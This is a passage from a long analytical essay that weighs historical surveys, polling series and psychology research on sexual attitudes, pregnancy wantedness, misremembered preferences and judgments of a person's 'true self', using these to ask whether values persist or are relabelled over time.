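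A young wife's form is harder to interpret. She first wrote that her ideal, as far as she had one, was intercourse once a month if both partners wanted it. She then crossed this out and wrote that she had "become convinced" that the ideal was none except for reproduction, though this was often hard to live up to. The relabelling view predicts that people's answers will be unsettled before a change, and hers was. But she may have changed her mind after reading or hearing something, and one form is not enough to tell whether she was undecided or had been converted.

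### Counting the answers

American Heritage reports that 30 women marked reproduction as the primary purpose of intercourse and that 24 thought pleasure was a worthy purpose in itself. Some women gave both answers, so a historian could accurately write either that two-thirds of the women thought sex was for reproduction or that more than half thought it was for pleasure.

The two totals add up to 54, so if all 45 women answered, between 9 and 24 of them named both purposes. The table gives the results under five ways of coding the answers.

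| Coding rule | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Reproduction, with or without pleasure | 30 |
| Pleasure, with or without reproduction | 24 |
| Both | 9 to 24 |
| Reproduction but not pleasure | 6 to 21 |
| Pleasure but not reproduction | 0 to 15 |

The ranges also depend on how many women answered. Only 37 gave a view on whether intercourse was a necessity. If the same 37 answered the question about its purpose, at least 17 of them must have named both purposes. James MaHood and Kristine Wenburg published the forms in 1980, so a reader can replace the ranges with exact numbers, but would still have to decide which row represents attitudes to sex without procreation.

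The women in the fourth row named reproduction and left pleasure out, but some of them may still have welcomed sex that could not lead to a child. A woman could leave pleasure out and still value intercourse as an expression of love, and several respondents described it as a spiritual union. The first row is even less informative, because many people who live with reliable contraception still say that sex is for having children. In *What Americans Believe About Sex*, a poll by the Christian research firm Barna, 60% of American adults chose reproduction when asked to pick one or more phrases for what sex is for, and 63% chose expressing intimacy between two people who love each other. Counted in the same way, about 67% of Mosher's respondents named reproduction. The two polls offered different options to very different samples, so the closeness of the figures means little.

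Asking people what sex is for is also different from asking what they would choose. Agnes, Beatrice and Clara placed the same total value on sex and children but divided it differently, and each could have ticked both boxes. Mosher did not ask the hypothetical questions that would have distinguished them, though one respondent came close to answering them. She thought that sex made men love their wives more even if the couple had no children, and she was glad that nature had provided it.

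Mosher's question about the ideal frequency of intercourse has a similar gap, because she did not tell the women whether to imagine a safe method of contraception. A woman who would have liked intercourse twice a week without the risk of pregnancy could sensibly give her ideal as twice a month. So although the women as a group wanted less sex than they had, they may still have valued it.

The counts of women who had experienced orgasm vary even more. Time's article gives 26, of whom 13 said always and 13 said sometimes, and another 11 who said never. American Heritage and Stanford Magazine both give 34. Mosher asked "Do you always have a venereal orgasm?", and a woman who wrote only "no" could have meant "not always" or "never".

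### Degler and Seidman

Before Degler found Mosher's survey forms, historians had relied heavily on advice books to learn about Victorian women. William Acton, an English doctor, wrote in 1865 that most women were not much troubled by sexual feelings of any kind. Degler argued that writers like Acton were telling women how to behave rather than describing how they did. Most of Mosher's respondents said they felt desire, which Degler took as a reason to doubt that women had put the ideology into practice. If he was right, later generations who thought sex had a value apart from children did not invent that value.

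Seidman (1989) re-examined the same forms in *Sexual Attitudes of Victorian and Post-Victorian Women*. He objected that answers to Mosher's question about orgasm don't show whether a woman usually had one, how it came about or what it meant to her. A count of women who had ever experienced orgasm would include one wife who reported only a single, incomplete orgasm in her married life, and not through intercourse.

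Seidman also pointed to the dates on the forms, noting that many historians think American sexual norms changed shortly before and after the First World War. Of the 36 forms that American Heritage counts as dated, 17 come from before 1900 and 19 from 1913 or later. More than half of the dated evidence for "Victorian" attitudes therefore comes from after Queen Victoria's death, and a single total for all the women could hide a change between the two groups. Degler could reply that most of the later respondents had also grown up in the nineteenth century. But a woman born in 1860 who filled in her form in 1913 may have been reporting what she had always thought or what she had recently come to think, and her date of birth doesn't show which.

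David and Sanderson also doubted that these couples were as untouched by Victorian teaching as Degler suggested, because the couples had so little sex. On their account, the ideology and the contraceptive technology supported each other. Couples who wanted few children and had only a syringe and a calendar needed to practise restraint, and a moral code that praised restraint made it easier to accept. If so, some of the women who wrote that sex should be rare may have been describing a practical solution as an ideal.

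The 45 women's use of birth control may generalise better than their attitudes. Their family sizes closely matched those of other urban professional men's wives in the 1910 census, which David and Sanderson take as evidence that their use of birth control was typical of their class. They grant that whether the women's attitudes were typical is a separate question. A woman willing to describe her orgasms to a biology student in 1892 may have differed from her neighbours in her attitudes to sex. Even if Mosher had drawn the 45 at random, the share who valued pleasure, 53%, would carry a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Her sample also included almost no poor women, farm wives or recent immigrants.

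Some married women in the 1890s valued sex apart from children and said so. Although they were only a few volunteers, their answers are enough to refute the claim that nobody held that value until reliable contraception arrived. Within this small group, the answers were also mixed, as Armstrong guessed they would be.

### Polls on birth control in the 1930s

American pollsters began asking national samples about birth control in the 1930s, more than twenty years before the pill. In 1936 George Gallup's organisation asked whether it should be legal to distribute information about birth control, and 70% of those with an opinion said yes. Two years later the *Ladies' Home Journal* reported that 79% of the women in its poll favoured birth control.

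The samples were much larger than Mosher's but had a different weakness, because pollsters let interviewers choose whom to approach as long as they filled quotas, such as a set number of men and a set number of people on low incomes. The political scientist Adam Berinsky explains that Gallup also wanted his samples to resemble voters, not the whole adult population, so they contained about two men for every woman and too few Black Southerners.

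The excess of men is fairly easy to correct. Suppose 66% of men and 78% of women had said yes to Gallup's question. His mix of men and women would give 70%, and an even split would give 72%. The interviewers' freedom to choose whom they interviewed is a more serious problem. If they filled their quotas with people who looked approachable and well educated, the poor women in the sample may not have resembled poor women in general, and reweighting the answers would not help.

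Even if the samples were good, the wording of the questions limits what the answers can show. Someone could want birth control information to be legal because a neighbour had nearly died in her seventh labour, and still think it wrong for a healthy couple to remain childless. The Anglican bishops of 1930 took much the same position. The polls show that most respondents accepted some separation of sex from procreation, but not how much, or whether they would have accepted it a generation earlier.

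### Attitudes to premarital sex

The best survey series on American attitudes covers sex before marriage, with consistent wording over decades. It is an imperfect substitute for a series on sex without procreation, since people may object to premarital sex because it breaks a religious rule or threatens marriage, whether or not it could lead to a child.

Evidence from before the 1970s is sparse. NORC, the University of Chicago research organisation that runs the General Social Survey (GSS), found only three short or patchy series from before 1960, and none shows a rise in approval of premarital sex. Yet NORC also found that premarital sex became steadily more common for decades before the 1960s. Among Americans born before 1910, 61% of men but only 12% of women reported having had intercourse before marriage. By 1988, about half of women aged 15 to 19 had done so.

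The share of Americans who told Gallup that sex before marriage was wrong fell from 68% in 1969 to 48% in 1973. The General Social Survey has asked a more detailed question since 1972, with answers from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". The share choosing "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 42% in the 1980s and 1990s, and reached 58% between 2010 and 2012.

The fall between 1969 and 1973 was too fast to be explained only by younger generations replacing older ones. Over four years, roughly 5% of adults die, and the number of young people who come of age equals about 10% of the adult population. Even if everyone who died had thought premarital sex wrong and every new adult thought it acceptable, the share calling it wrong would have fallen only from 68% to about 60%. Unless the two samples differed in some other way, the rest of the drop must have come from adults who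 answered differently than they would have four years earlier.

Generational replacement seems to have mattered more over the longer run. Researchers who separate the effects of age, survey year and birth cohort in the GSS attribute most of the later rise to differences between generations. They have to make an assumption to do this, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. If people become stricter as they age while the whole country becomes more permissive at the same rate, each cohort's answers will stay flat, as if nobody had changed. The generational explanation is plausible, but the survey answers alone do not prove it.

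A change in survey answers does not show whether people's values changed. A mother might have told Gallup in 1969 that premarital sex was wrong and in 1973 that it was not. She may have stopped valuing chastity. Or she may have objected all along because girls became pregnant and their boyfriends left them, and decided that this was less likely after the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that states could not deny contraceptives to unmarried people. In that case, she was still just as concerned for her daughter and had only changed her beliefs about the consequences. Gallup could have distinguished the two cases by asking in 1969 whether premarital sex would still be wrong if there were no risk of pregnancy.

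### The economists' case for constant tastes

Some economists would assume that the mother's underlying concern stayed the same. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

This sounds absurd if tastes are for things like opera tickets, since people plainly differ about opera, so Stigler and Becker placed tastes at a deeper level. In their theory, people want basic goods such as health or the enjoyment of music, and produce them using purchases, time and skill. The price of a basic good is everything someone must give up to produce it. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more enjoyment from another hour of it than a beginner does, so the price of enjoyment is lower for her. She listens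 more as the years go by, and an observer might say she has acquired a taste for music. Stigler and Becker would say that her taste stayed the same and the price of enjoying music fell for her.

The same reasoning applies easily to contraception. For Mosher's respondents, intercourse carried the risk of another pregnancy, with its dangers and burdens. The couple who went without sex for long periods did so because of this risk. When reliable contraception reduced it, couples like them could have more sex without any change in what they wanted. This explanation fits the wife in that couple well, because she described both the wish for sex and the risk herself. It is less obviously right for the wife who thought the ideal was abstinence except for reproduction, since she gave a moral reason rather than a practical one.

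In *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner try to explain moral attitudes as well. They model families in which a young woman weighs the pleasure of premarital sex against the risk of a birth outside marriage, which would damage her prospects. Her parents care about those prospects and can put effort into teaching her to be ashamed of premarital sex. The parents stop when further teaching would take more effort than it was worth to them.

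An example, with numbers that are not from their model, shows how technology can change norms. Suppose a daughter values an affair at 3 units. A pregnancy would do her 20 units of harm, but at 17 she thinks it would do only 5. If the risk of pregnancy is 40%, she expects 2 units of harm and goes ahead, while her parents expect 8 and want to stop her. A little more than 1 unit of shame would stop her, and they will instil it if they think it worth the effort. If contraception reduces the risk to 10%, even her parents expect only 2 units of harm, so they no longer have a reason to teach her shame. She will then grow up thinking that premarital sex is acceptable, although her parents care about her as much as earlier parents cared about their daughters.

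In the model, what people basically care about stays the same, including the enjoyment of sex and parents' concern for their children. When the reliability of contraception changes, so do people's behaviour, the effort parents put into moral teaching and the shame that young women feel. Churches and governments also have less reason to teach strict rules as the risk of pregnancy falls.

This account fits the order of events. Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues note that in 1968 only about 15% of American women were permissive about premarital sex, although about 40% of 19-year-old women had experienced it. The model also implies that parents with less to lose from a daughter's pregnancy, who tend to be poorer, will teach less shame. It explains the speed of the change after 1969 less well. If people learn shame from their parents in childhood, attitudes should shift mainly as generations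 replace one another, but many adults evidently changed their answers within four years. Perhaps some of them had been giving the answer they wanted their children to hear, and stopped when it no longer served a purpose.

Whether values survive in this model depends on which of its parts someone calls a value. The parents' concern for their daughter persists, but her belief that premarital sex is shameful does not, and the GSS question measures something much closer to that belief. Noonan's account of the ban on contraception is similar, in that the rule changes while the goods behind it last. But Noonan at least looked for earlier writers who had named those goods, whereas the economists assume constant tastes in order to build their model. A good fit to the data therefore shows only that constant tastes could have produced the change.

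Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis could not be proved directly, and defended it by how much behaviour it could explain. A specific version can still fail. For example, an economist might state in advance that the only things at stake are sex, children and the risk of pregnancy. If women in one decade said they would refuse sex without procreation even if it were safe and free, and the same women later said they would accept it on the same terms, that version would be wrong. The general thesis would survive, because its defender could add another basic good, such as the respect of one's neighbours, and say that it had become easier or harder to obtain. O'Neil's defence of the Church on usury has the same weakness, because someone could choose the condition after seeing the reversal.

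The young wife in Mosher's survey revised her ideal on the same form during the first year of her marriage, and no new contraceptive explains the change. She wrote only that she had become convinced, but Stigler and Becker could say that she had learned something about how intercourse affected her health, and that her taste for health had not changed.

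## How people recall what they used to want

The young wife in Mosher's survey crossed out her first answer instead of erasing it, so both versions survive. Most people who change their minds leave only the later version. But some modern surveys question the same people every few years, so researchers can compare what people say they used to want with what they said at the time. If people relabel their values, their accounts of the past should resemble their present views more than their original answers do.

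### Whether a birth was wanted

Most of the evidence is about wanting children. Demographers call a birth unwanted if the mother wanted no more children when she conceived, and mistimed if she wanted a child but not yet. Surveys usually ask her which it was after the birth. *Prospective versus retrospective measurement of unwanted fertility* (Rackin and Morgan, 2018) gives the wording from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a sample of young Americans since 1979. Interviewers ask a mother about the time just before the pregnancy: "did you want to become pregnant when you did?" She can answer that she did, that it didn't matter, that she didn't want to at that time, or that she didn't want any children, or any more children, at all.

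Researchers expected mothers' answers to understate unwanted births, because a mother may not like to tell an interviewer that she hadn't wanted her child. Rosenzweig and Wolpin (1993), in *Maternal Expectations and Ex Post Rationalizations*, found that on balance the answers overstated them. They studied 3,233 women from the same survey who had given birth by 1986, and combined the women's answers from before and after a birth with the baby's birthweight. Parents were more likely to say afterwards that they had wanted a child if the birth had turned out well. But parents also seemed to have been too optimistic about what their children would be like, and a disappointed parent could say she hadn't wanted a child she had in fact wanted at conception. Rosenzweig and Wolpin estimated that published statistics overstated the share of births due to contraceptive failure by 26% (12.6% instead of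 10%, for example).

Joyce, Kaestner and Korenman (2002), in *On the Validity of Retrospective Assessments of Pregnancy Intention*, used the same survey and found no such bias. They compared answers that women gave during pregnancy with answers given after the birth. Some pregnant women don't yet know they are pregnant or don't tell the interviewer, and if this is more common when the pregnancy is unplanned, the answers collected during pregnancy will include too few unplanned pregnancies. Joyce and colleagues used later interviews to work out who had been pregnant on the day of an earlier one. Whether an interview falls during a pregnancy is largely a matter of timing, so they could use this as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that should be unrelated to whether the woman wanted the child. After this correction, they found no evidence that asking after the birth gave misleading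 estimates of the number of unintended births or of their consequences.

They also looked at a small group of women who had answered both during pregnancy and after the birth. According to Rackin and Morgan, these 240 women described 30% of the pregnancies as unplanned in 1990 and 28% in 1992.

The two studies reach different results partly because they use different standards. Rosenzweig and Wolpin wanted to know which births happened only because contraception had failed, while Joyce and colleagues took what women said once they were pregnant as their standard. Suppose a woman who wants no more children finds out in March that she is pregnant, and by May she is glad. In June, and again two years later, she will say that she wanted the child. Her answers will be consistent but wrong about what she wanted before she learned she was pregnant.

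*An Assessment of Childbearing Preferences in Northern Malawi* covers the missing period, because interviewers asked the women what they wanted before they had conceived. In 250 of the pregnancies or births in the study, the woman had previously said she wanted no more children. When asked later, women described only 14% of these as unwanted. Those asked during pregnancy and those asked after the birth gave similar answers. This suggests that much of the revision happens before the baby arrives, when Joyce and colleagues could not have seen it.

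Another Malawian survey suggests some revision after the birth as well. Yeatman and Sennott interviewed more than 1,000 young women every four months for two and a half years. *On the Stability of Reported Pregnancy Intentions from Pregnancy to 1 Year* reports that their estimates of unintended pregnancy agreed most closely when they came from the last interview before conception and the interview during pregnancy. Later answers tended to understate how many pregnancies were unintended.

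### Changed minds and changed memories

Several other surveys have recorded women's wishes both before and after conception. The table is based on Rackin and Morgan's summary, except for the Malawian figures, which come from the original study.

| Women interviewed | Sample size | Unwanted, by the earlier answer | Unwanted, by the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White American women in stable first marriages, from 1970 | 783 | 19% | 17% |
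| Morocco, from 1992 | 703 | 35% | 21% |
| Four Indian states, from 1998 | 2,387 | 27% | 11% |
| Northern Malawi, from 2008 | 1,121 | 22% | 4% |
| American women in the Youth survey, 1979–2010 | 6,495 | 26% | 9% |

The gap is small among the married white Americans of the 1970s and large everywhere else, but it doesn't have to come from faulty memory. A woman may tell an interviewer in 2000 that she wants no more children, change her mind in 2001 and conceive in 2002. If she later says she wanted the child when she conceived, she is remembering correctly, because her answer from 2000 was out of date by then.

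Rackin and Morgan tried to separate the two explanations in the American data. The earlier answers came on average 1.8 years before the birth, which left plenty of time for a change of mind. They therefore looked separately at births to women who had never, in any earlier interview, gone from expecting no more children to expecting another. If changes of mind explained the whole gap, it should have nearly disappeared for these women. But 61% of their third and later births were unwanted by the earlier answer, and only 19% by the later one. The earlier question asked how many children a woman expected rather than how many she wanted, but Rackin and Morgan cite evidence that the answers rarely differ.

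The Malawian figures allow another rough check. Of every 100 women who wanted no more children, 62 said the same about a year later (or had been sterilised), 20 now wanted another or were unsure, and 18 had become pregnant or given birth. Women later described 86% of such pregnancies as wanted or mistimed. If all these descriptions were accurate, about 15 of the 18 must have changed their minds before conceiving. In total, 35 women in 100 would then have changed their minds within a year, and they would have become pregnant about eleven times as often as the other 65. A difference that large seems unlikely, because in the same study couples who both wanted a child within three years had only about four times the odds of conceiving in that period as couples who both wanted none.

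The mother's circumstances when she is asked also affect her answer. Rackin and Morgan compared married women who had a third or later child at 35 or older with unmarried women who had their first before 22. Their model gives a 36% chance that an older mother had expected no more children but later called the birth wanted, and a 1% chance that she had expected a child but later called the birth unwanted. For the young unmarried mothers, the chances are 4% and 11%. An extra child fits more easily into the older woman's life, while the younger woman may have wanted a child eventually but found this one hard to cope with.

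This helps explain why Rosenzweig and Wolpin found a bias in the other direction. A mother's memory may shift towards "wanted" or "unwanted" depending on how things turned out. Smith-Greenaway (2016) found a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa, where mothers more often said a pregnancy had been unintended if the child was in poor health. Neglect of unwanted children could explain that result, but it should also make those children more likely to die, and mothers whose child had died were less likely to call the pregnancy unintended. Grief seems a better explanation for these mothers' answers, whether it changed what they remembered or only what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

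Recent American studies have had less consistent results. In *A Multidimensional and Longitudinal Exploratory Study of the Stability of Pregnancy Contexts*, 68 women who gave birth later described their pregnancies as better planned than they had at first, but not as more wanted. In *Pregnancy intentions by sexual orientation among pregnancies across the life course* (2026), women who were asked longer after a pregnancy were less likely to say they had been trying to conceive, the opposite of the paper's hypothesis. The pregnancies recalled after longer intervals also happened earlier, when fewer may have been planned, so the result is weak evidence about memory.

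### Recalling a number

Mothers who are asked whether a birth was wanted have to judge an actual child. Müller, Hamory and colleagues (2022), in *The illusion of stable fertility preferences*, instead asked women how many children they wanted. Between 2003 and 2005, interviewers in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya, asked 351 young women, most of them aged 17 to 22, how many children they would like to have in total if they could choose exactly. Three to five years later, interviewers found 277 of them, asked again, and also asked what number each woman would have given three years before.

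About 60% of the women had changed how many children they wanted, but more than 70% believed they had not. Of those who had changed, 9% remembered their earlier number. Most women gave their present number as their past one. Of the women who now wanted fewer children than before, 25% knew that their number had gone down, while 12% of those who now wanted more knew that it had gone up.

Müller and colleagues suggest that women have reasons to forget an increase in the number of children they want. People in Busia associate small families with education and modern life, so a woman may not want to think that she lost control of her family's size. It may also seem cruel to imply that she once did not want a child she now has or soon will have. A general wish to appear consistent would not explain the difference between increases and decreases, because it should affect both equally.

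Some of the changes may not be real. A woman who has always been torn between wanting three and four children might say three in 2004 and four in 2008, and she would be right to say that she hadn't changed. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the recorded change is noise of this kind. But the women's answers about childbearing did help predict births, since 59% of those who expected a child within two years had one, compared with 30% of those who did not.

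The same survey tested how well women could predict what they would want. In the first interview, about a quarter expected to want more children if all of theirs turned out to be the same sex. Researchers later looked at women in a larger sample from the same project who had reached the number of children they wanted and had only daughters or only sons. Of those with only daughters, 67% raised the number they wanted, as did 50% of those with only sons. People may be similarly bad at answering the hypothetical questions that would have distinguished Agnes, Beatrice and Clara. If Agnes had told an interviewer that she would never want sex without children, she might have sincerely and accurately described her values at the time but predicted her later ones badly, so her later choices could differ from her answer.

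### Recalling an opinion

Parents have special reasons to revise what they remember about their children, but people also misremember opinions unrelated to family. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on American high-school students. They first asked the students for their views on social issues, including busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to reduce racial segregation.

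A couple of weeks later, some of the students discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a student who was secretly working with the experimenters and had prepared arguments against the view the others held. These arguments moved many students towards the opposite side. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers fairly well. Those whose views had shifted remembered their old position as much closer to their new one than it had been. The psychology blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes* concludes that people can become convinced they have always held a new attitude.

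The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a survey can provide. Both groups had the same time to forget, so forgetting alone can't explain why only one was so inaccurate. The comparison group's more accurate recall also shows that the original answers were definite enough to remember.

In *Stability and change in political attitudes*, Markus (1986) used a survey that had followed a group of Americans since their last year of high school in 1965, along with their parents. In 1973, participants gave their views on issues such as women's equality and the legalisation of marijuana. In 1982, they gave their current views and tried to recall what they had said nine years earlier. Their recollections were generally closer to their current views than to their recorded answers.

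Some of Markus's respondents may have had little to remember. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe Philip Converse's earlier finding that some people's answers to certain political questions varied almost at random from one survey to the next. Converse called these "non-attitudes". Someone who picked a number on a scale in 1973 without much thought can't recall her reasons in 1982, so she may report her current view instead. This explanation is less plausible for busing, which was bitterly contested at the time. Students in the comparison group had no trouble recalling their views on it.

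Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported the same result in two studies in 2018. Students gave their opinion on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and later read a one-sided text about it. Those whose text contradicted their opinion were more likely to change their minds, and their memories of what they had first believed tended to shift towards what they now believed. Unlike in the 1973 experiment, the students read alone instead of arguing with a classmate, which suggests that the effect does not depend on social pressure within a group.

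### Michael Ross's explanation

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct their past attitudes in two steps. They begin with what they think now, because that is easy to find out. Then they judge whether they are likely to have changed, using a general theory about how stable such attitudes are. Most people assume that their political opinions and basic wishes are fairly stable, so they conclude that they used to think roughly what they think today.

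If Ross is right, people who expect to have changed should make the opposite mistake and remember a difference that never existed. He and Michael Conway tested this in 1984 with a course meant to improve university students' study skills. They asked students to rate their own skills, then gave some of them the course and put the others on a waiting list. Afterwards both groups tried to recall their original ratings. The students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not raise their grades, but they had expected to improve, and remembering a lower starting point made it seem that they had.

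Ross's explanation therefore doesn't predict that people will always claim to have been consistent. Someone who believes that marriage, migration or a religious conversion transforms people may exaggerate how different she used to be. Ross's explanation also accounts for only part of the Kenyan results, because women who believe that wishes are stable should overlook increases and decreases alike. Müller and colleagues' suggestion that women avoid an unwelcome conclusion about their children would have to explain the rest.

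### How much a recollection is worth

The Kenyan percentages can be used to estimate how often women are right when they say they have always wanted the same number of children. About 30% of all the women recalled their earlier number correctly. Women whose number had changed account for only about 5 of those 30 percentage points, since 60% of women had changed and 9% of them recalled correctly. The other 25 points come from women whose number had stayed the same. But more than 70% of all the women said their number had stayed the same, so only about 35% of those who said so were right. An interviewer who simply assumed, without asking, that every woman's number had stayed the same would have been right about 40% of the time.

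These figures are rounded and come from one group of young women. Older people with settled families might remember their earlier wishes more accurately. Still, a sincere "I always wanted this" is weak evidence for the persistence view, because people say it just as readily when their wishes have changed.

Mosher's forms include both current views and memories of earlier ones. The wife born in 1860 who believed in intercourse for its own sake was describing what she wanted when she filled in the form, so her evidence does not depend on memory. The woman born in 1867 was relying on memory when she wrote that she had once thought sex was only for reproduction. People usually underestimate how much they have changed, which is a reason to believe her. But she may have thought that marriage teaches women about sex, in which case Ross would expect her to exaggerate how much she had changed.

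These memory errors don't show that people had no earlier value. Researchers can call a memory biased only because they have a record of the earlier answer. If a Kenyan woman said in 2004 that she wanted three children, said five in 2008, and then misremembered her 2004 answer as five, the natural reading is that she used to want three, now wants five and has forgotten the change. On that reading, her old value was replaced and she mistakenly claims that it persisted. This fits the weaker version of the relabelling view, in which there was a fact about what people wanted and they later forgot it, but it does not support the stronger version.

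The stronger version needs evidence about the first answer. Müller and colleagues suspect that many of the young women had no fixed wish when they were first interviewed and answered by guessing what "successful people around here" would say. They may be right, but errors in later recall can't confirm it. A woman who had longed for exactly three children and one who had said three to satisfy the interviewer could both want five a few years later and sincerely say they always had.

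## Which desires people call a person's true self

People can know all the facts about two past desires and still disagree about which was the "true" one. This is different from a factual mistake, such as a woman misremembering how many children she once wanted. One wife in Mosher's survey thought the ideal was abstinence except for reproduction, although her other answers suggest that she enjoyed sex. Readers could take either the ideal or the enjoyment as what she really valued.

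Psychologists use "true self" to mean the part of a person that others, or the person herself, regard as who she really is. Much of the research on how people identify it builds on three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), which tested whether observers' moral views affect what they count as someone's true self.

### Judging a stranger who has changed

In the first study, 130 people read short stories about someone very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed. Some characters improved, some got worse, and others made a morally neutral change, such as switching to a different kind of computer. Readers said whether each change came from the character's true self (the deepest part of his being) or his surface self (what he had learned from society or other people). They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self if it was an improvement.

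The second study asked 201 people, who had to describe themselves as liberal or conservative, about politically charged changes. In four stories the characters became religious, patriotic, monogamous or heterosexual. In the other four they began to support the environment, treat the sexes equally or act generously, or stopped vandalising abortion clinics. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay* gives the wording for Ralph, who used to put financial success first and now does a poorly paid job that benefits others. Participants rated how far they agreed that "there was always something deep within Ralph" calling him to change, and that this true self then emerged. They agreed more when the change matched their own politics.

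Because this statement includes the word "always", anyone who agrees with it is claiming that the value existed before the change and persisted through it. The stories described only what the characters used to do and what they did after the change, yet readers were more willing to say that the new value had been there all along if they approved of it.

### The case of Mark

The third study described a man named Mark whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version, he is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and coaches gay people to resist their attractions. He is attracted to men himself and openly discusses this as a personal struggle. In the other version, he is a secular humanist who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and coaches people to resist negative feelings about it. He has a negative feeling himself when he thinks of same-sex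 couples, and he discusses this just as openly.

The table shows what readers counted as Mark's true self. The percentages come from *Good Selves, True Selves*, by the philosophers Faraci and Shoemaker, and some are approximate. The last column covers the remaining readers, including any who chose only Mark's beliefs.

| Mark's beliefs | Readers | Only his feelings | Both feelings and beliefs | Other answers |
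|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is wrong | Liberals | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Homosexuality is wrong | Conservatives | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Homosexuality is acceptable | Liberals | 38% | 43% | 19% |
| Homosexuality is acceptable | Conservatives | 68% | 20% | 12% |

When Mark was a Christian, liberals were about twice as likely as conservatives to say that only his desire for men was his true self. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to choose only his feelings when he was a humanist. In both cases, readers who disapproved of Mark's beliefs were more inclined to exclude them from his true self.

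Later summaries often overstate the split between liberals and conservatives. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman write in *The True Self* that liberals think homosexual urges are part of the true self and conservatives think they are not. But about 68% of the conservatives included the Christian Mark's attraction to men in his true self, either alone or together with his beliefs, and their most common answer was "both". In all four groups, most readers counted Mark's feelings as part of his true self, so politics affected their answers but did not fully determine them.

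In 2011, Knobe had discussed Mark Pierpont, a real man in a similar position. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, members of the public tend to think that Pierpont's sexual urges reveal who he is, while most philosophers identify a person with the commitments he endorses. In The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Noah Millman rejects the choice between these views and suggests that Pierpont would see his real self as the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression come from him. This is a reasonable description of many people with a bundled value whose parts have separated, and it would explain why so many readers answered "both".

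### The replication

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The table compares effect sizes using partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors.

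| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change, when readers chose between true and surface self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good, bad or neutral change, when readers gave a rating | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the reader's politics and the direction of the change | 0.04 | 0.35 |

All three effects held up, though the first two were smaller than before. Lee and Feldman had expected them to shrink because they thought the original estimates were too high. Readers attributed about 68% of good changes to the true self, compared with 54% of bad ones and 37% of neutral ones. So people do not simply exclude bad behaviour from the true self.

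The results also varied between stories. When a character's drinking problem got better, 267 readers attributed the change to his true self and 133 to his surface self. When it got worse, the figures were 139 and 238. But readers were more likely to attribute a boss's change to the true self when it was for the worse, and the story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference. When readers instead rated how true the person was now being to himself, the results for all eight stories fitted the original theory.

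The political effect was far larger than in 2014. One reason may be that Lee and Feldman let people call themselves "independent" or "other", so fewer moderates ended up in the liberal and conservative groups. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was almost as large when they placed everyone on a seven-point political scale.

Conservatives and liberals disagreed mostly about the conservative changes. On a scale from 1 to 9, conservatives rated these 6.63 on average and liberals 4.89. For the liberal changes, conservatives averaged 5.57 and liberals 6.11. The smaller gap is unsurprising, since the "liberal" stories included a greedy person who became generous, and many conservatives admire generosity.

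Lee and Feldman left out the study about Mark because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive subject on which American attitudes were changing fast. Their replication therefore supports the general finding that people's judgments of someone's true self depend on their own values, but not the percentages for Mark.

### Misanthropes and other cultures

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether only Americans, or only people who think well of others, believe that everyone is good deep down. They first gave Americans a questionnaire that measures distrust of other people, and found that even misanthropes tended to see the true self as good. They then compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to define themselves more by their relationships. The tendency to see the true self as good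 was of similar size in all four countries.

Strohminger and colleagues also cite research in which Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans considered moral traits more central to a person than any other psychological trait. The Tibetans did so even though Buddhism denies that there is a self.

All of these people were alive in the twenty-first century. A commenter in Cognition and Culture's online *'True self' Journal Club* objects that the idea of a true self is modern and Western, and that for a long time people regarded the social self as the true one. If so, a medieval theologian may never have asked which of a usurer's desires was authentic. This is only a limited problem for the relabelling view, because the relabelling is done by people who now look back on the Middle Ages, and they do have the concept.

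### A fiction or a general habit of thought

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, for two reasons. First, its content depends on who is judging. Besides the political results, they cite evidence that people who score high on psychopathy put less weight on moral traits when judging whether someone is still the same person. Second, evidence hardly affects the belief, since people will call someone good deep down even when everything he does suggests otherwise. Experiments had removed this tendency only by telling readers outright that a character was bad deep down, and even then readers saw him as bad less strongly than they would otherwise have seen him as good.

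This is a good reason not to treat such judgments as evidence about the person being judged, but a weaker reason to think that no desire is more central to him than another. Liberals and conservatives also disagree about whether a tax will reduce employment, and many of them make the forecast that suits their politics, but the tax will either reduce employment or not. Economists can count jobs later, whereas nobody has an agreed test for Mark's true self. Some philosophers have tried to supply one by asking what a person would want under ideal conditions.

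Another interpretation is that belief in a good true self comes from psychological essentialism, the general tendency to think that things have a hidden essence. People seem to assume that this essence is good. In one experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, participants read about a nation with morally good laws in some regions and morally bad laws in others. They tended to think the good laws reflected what the nation really was. Other studies found similar results for rock bands, universities, scientific papers and conferences. Strohminger and colleagues think wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because they doubt that anyone has a motive to believe all conferences are good deep down.

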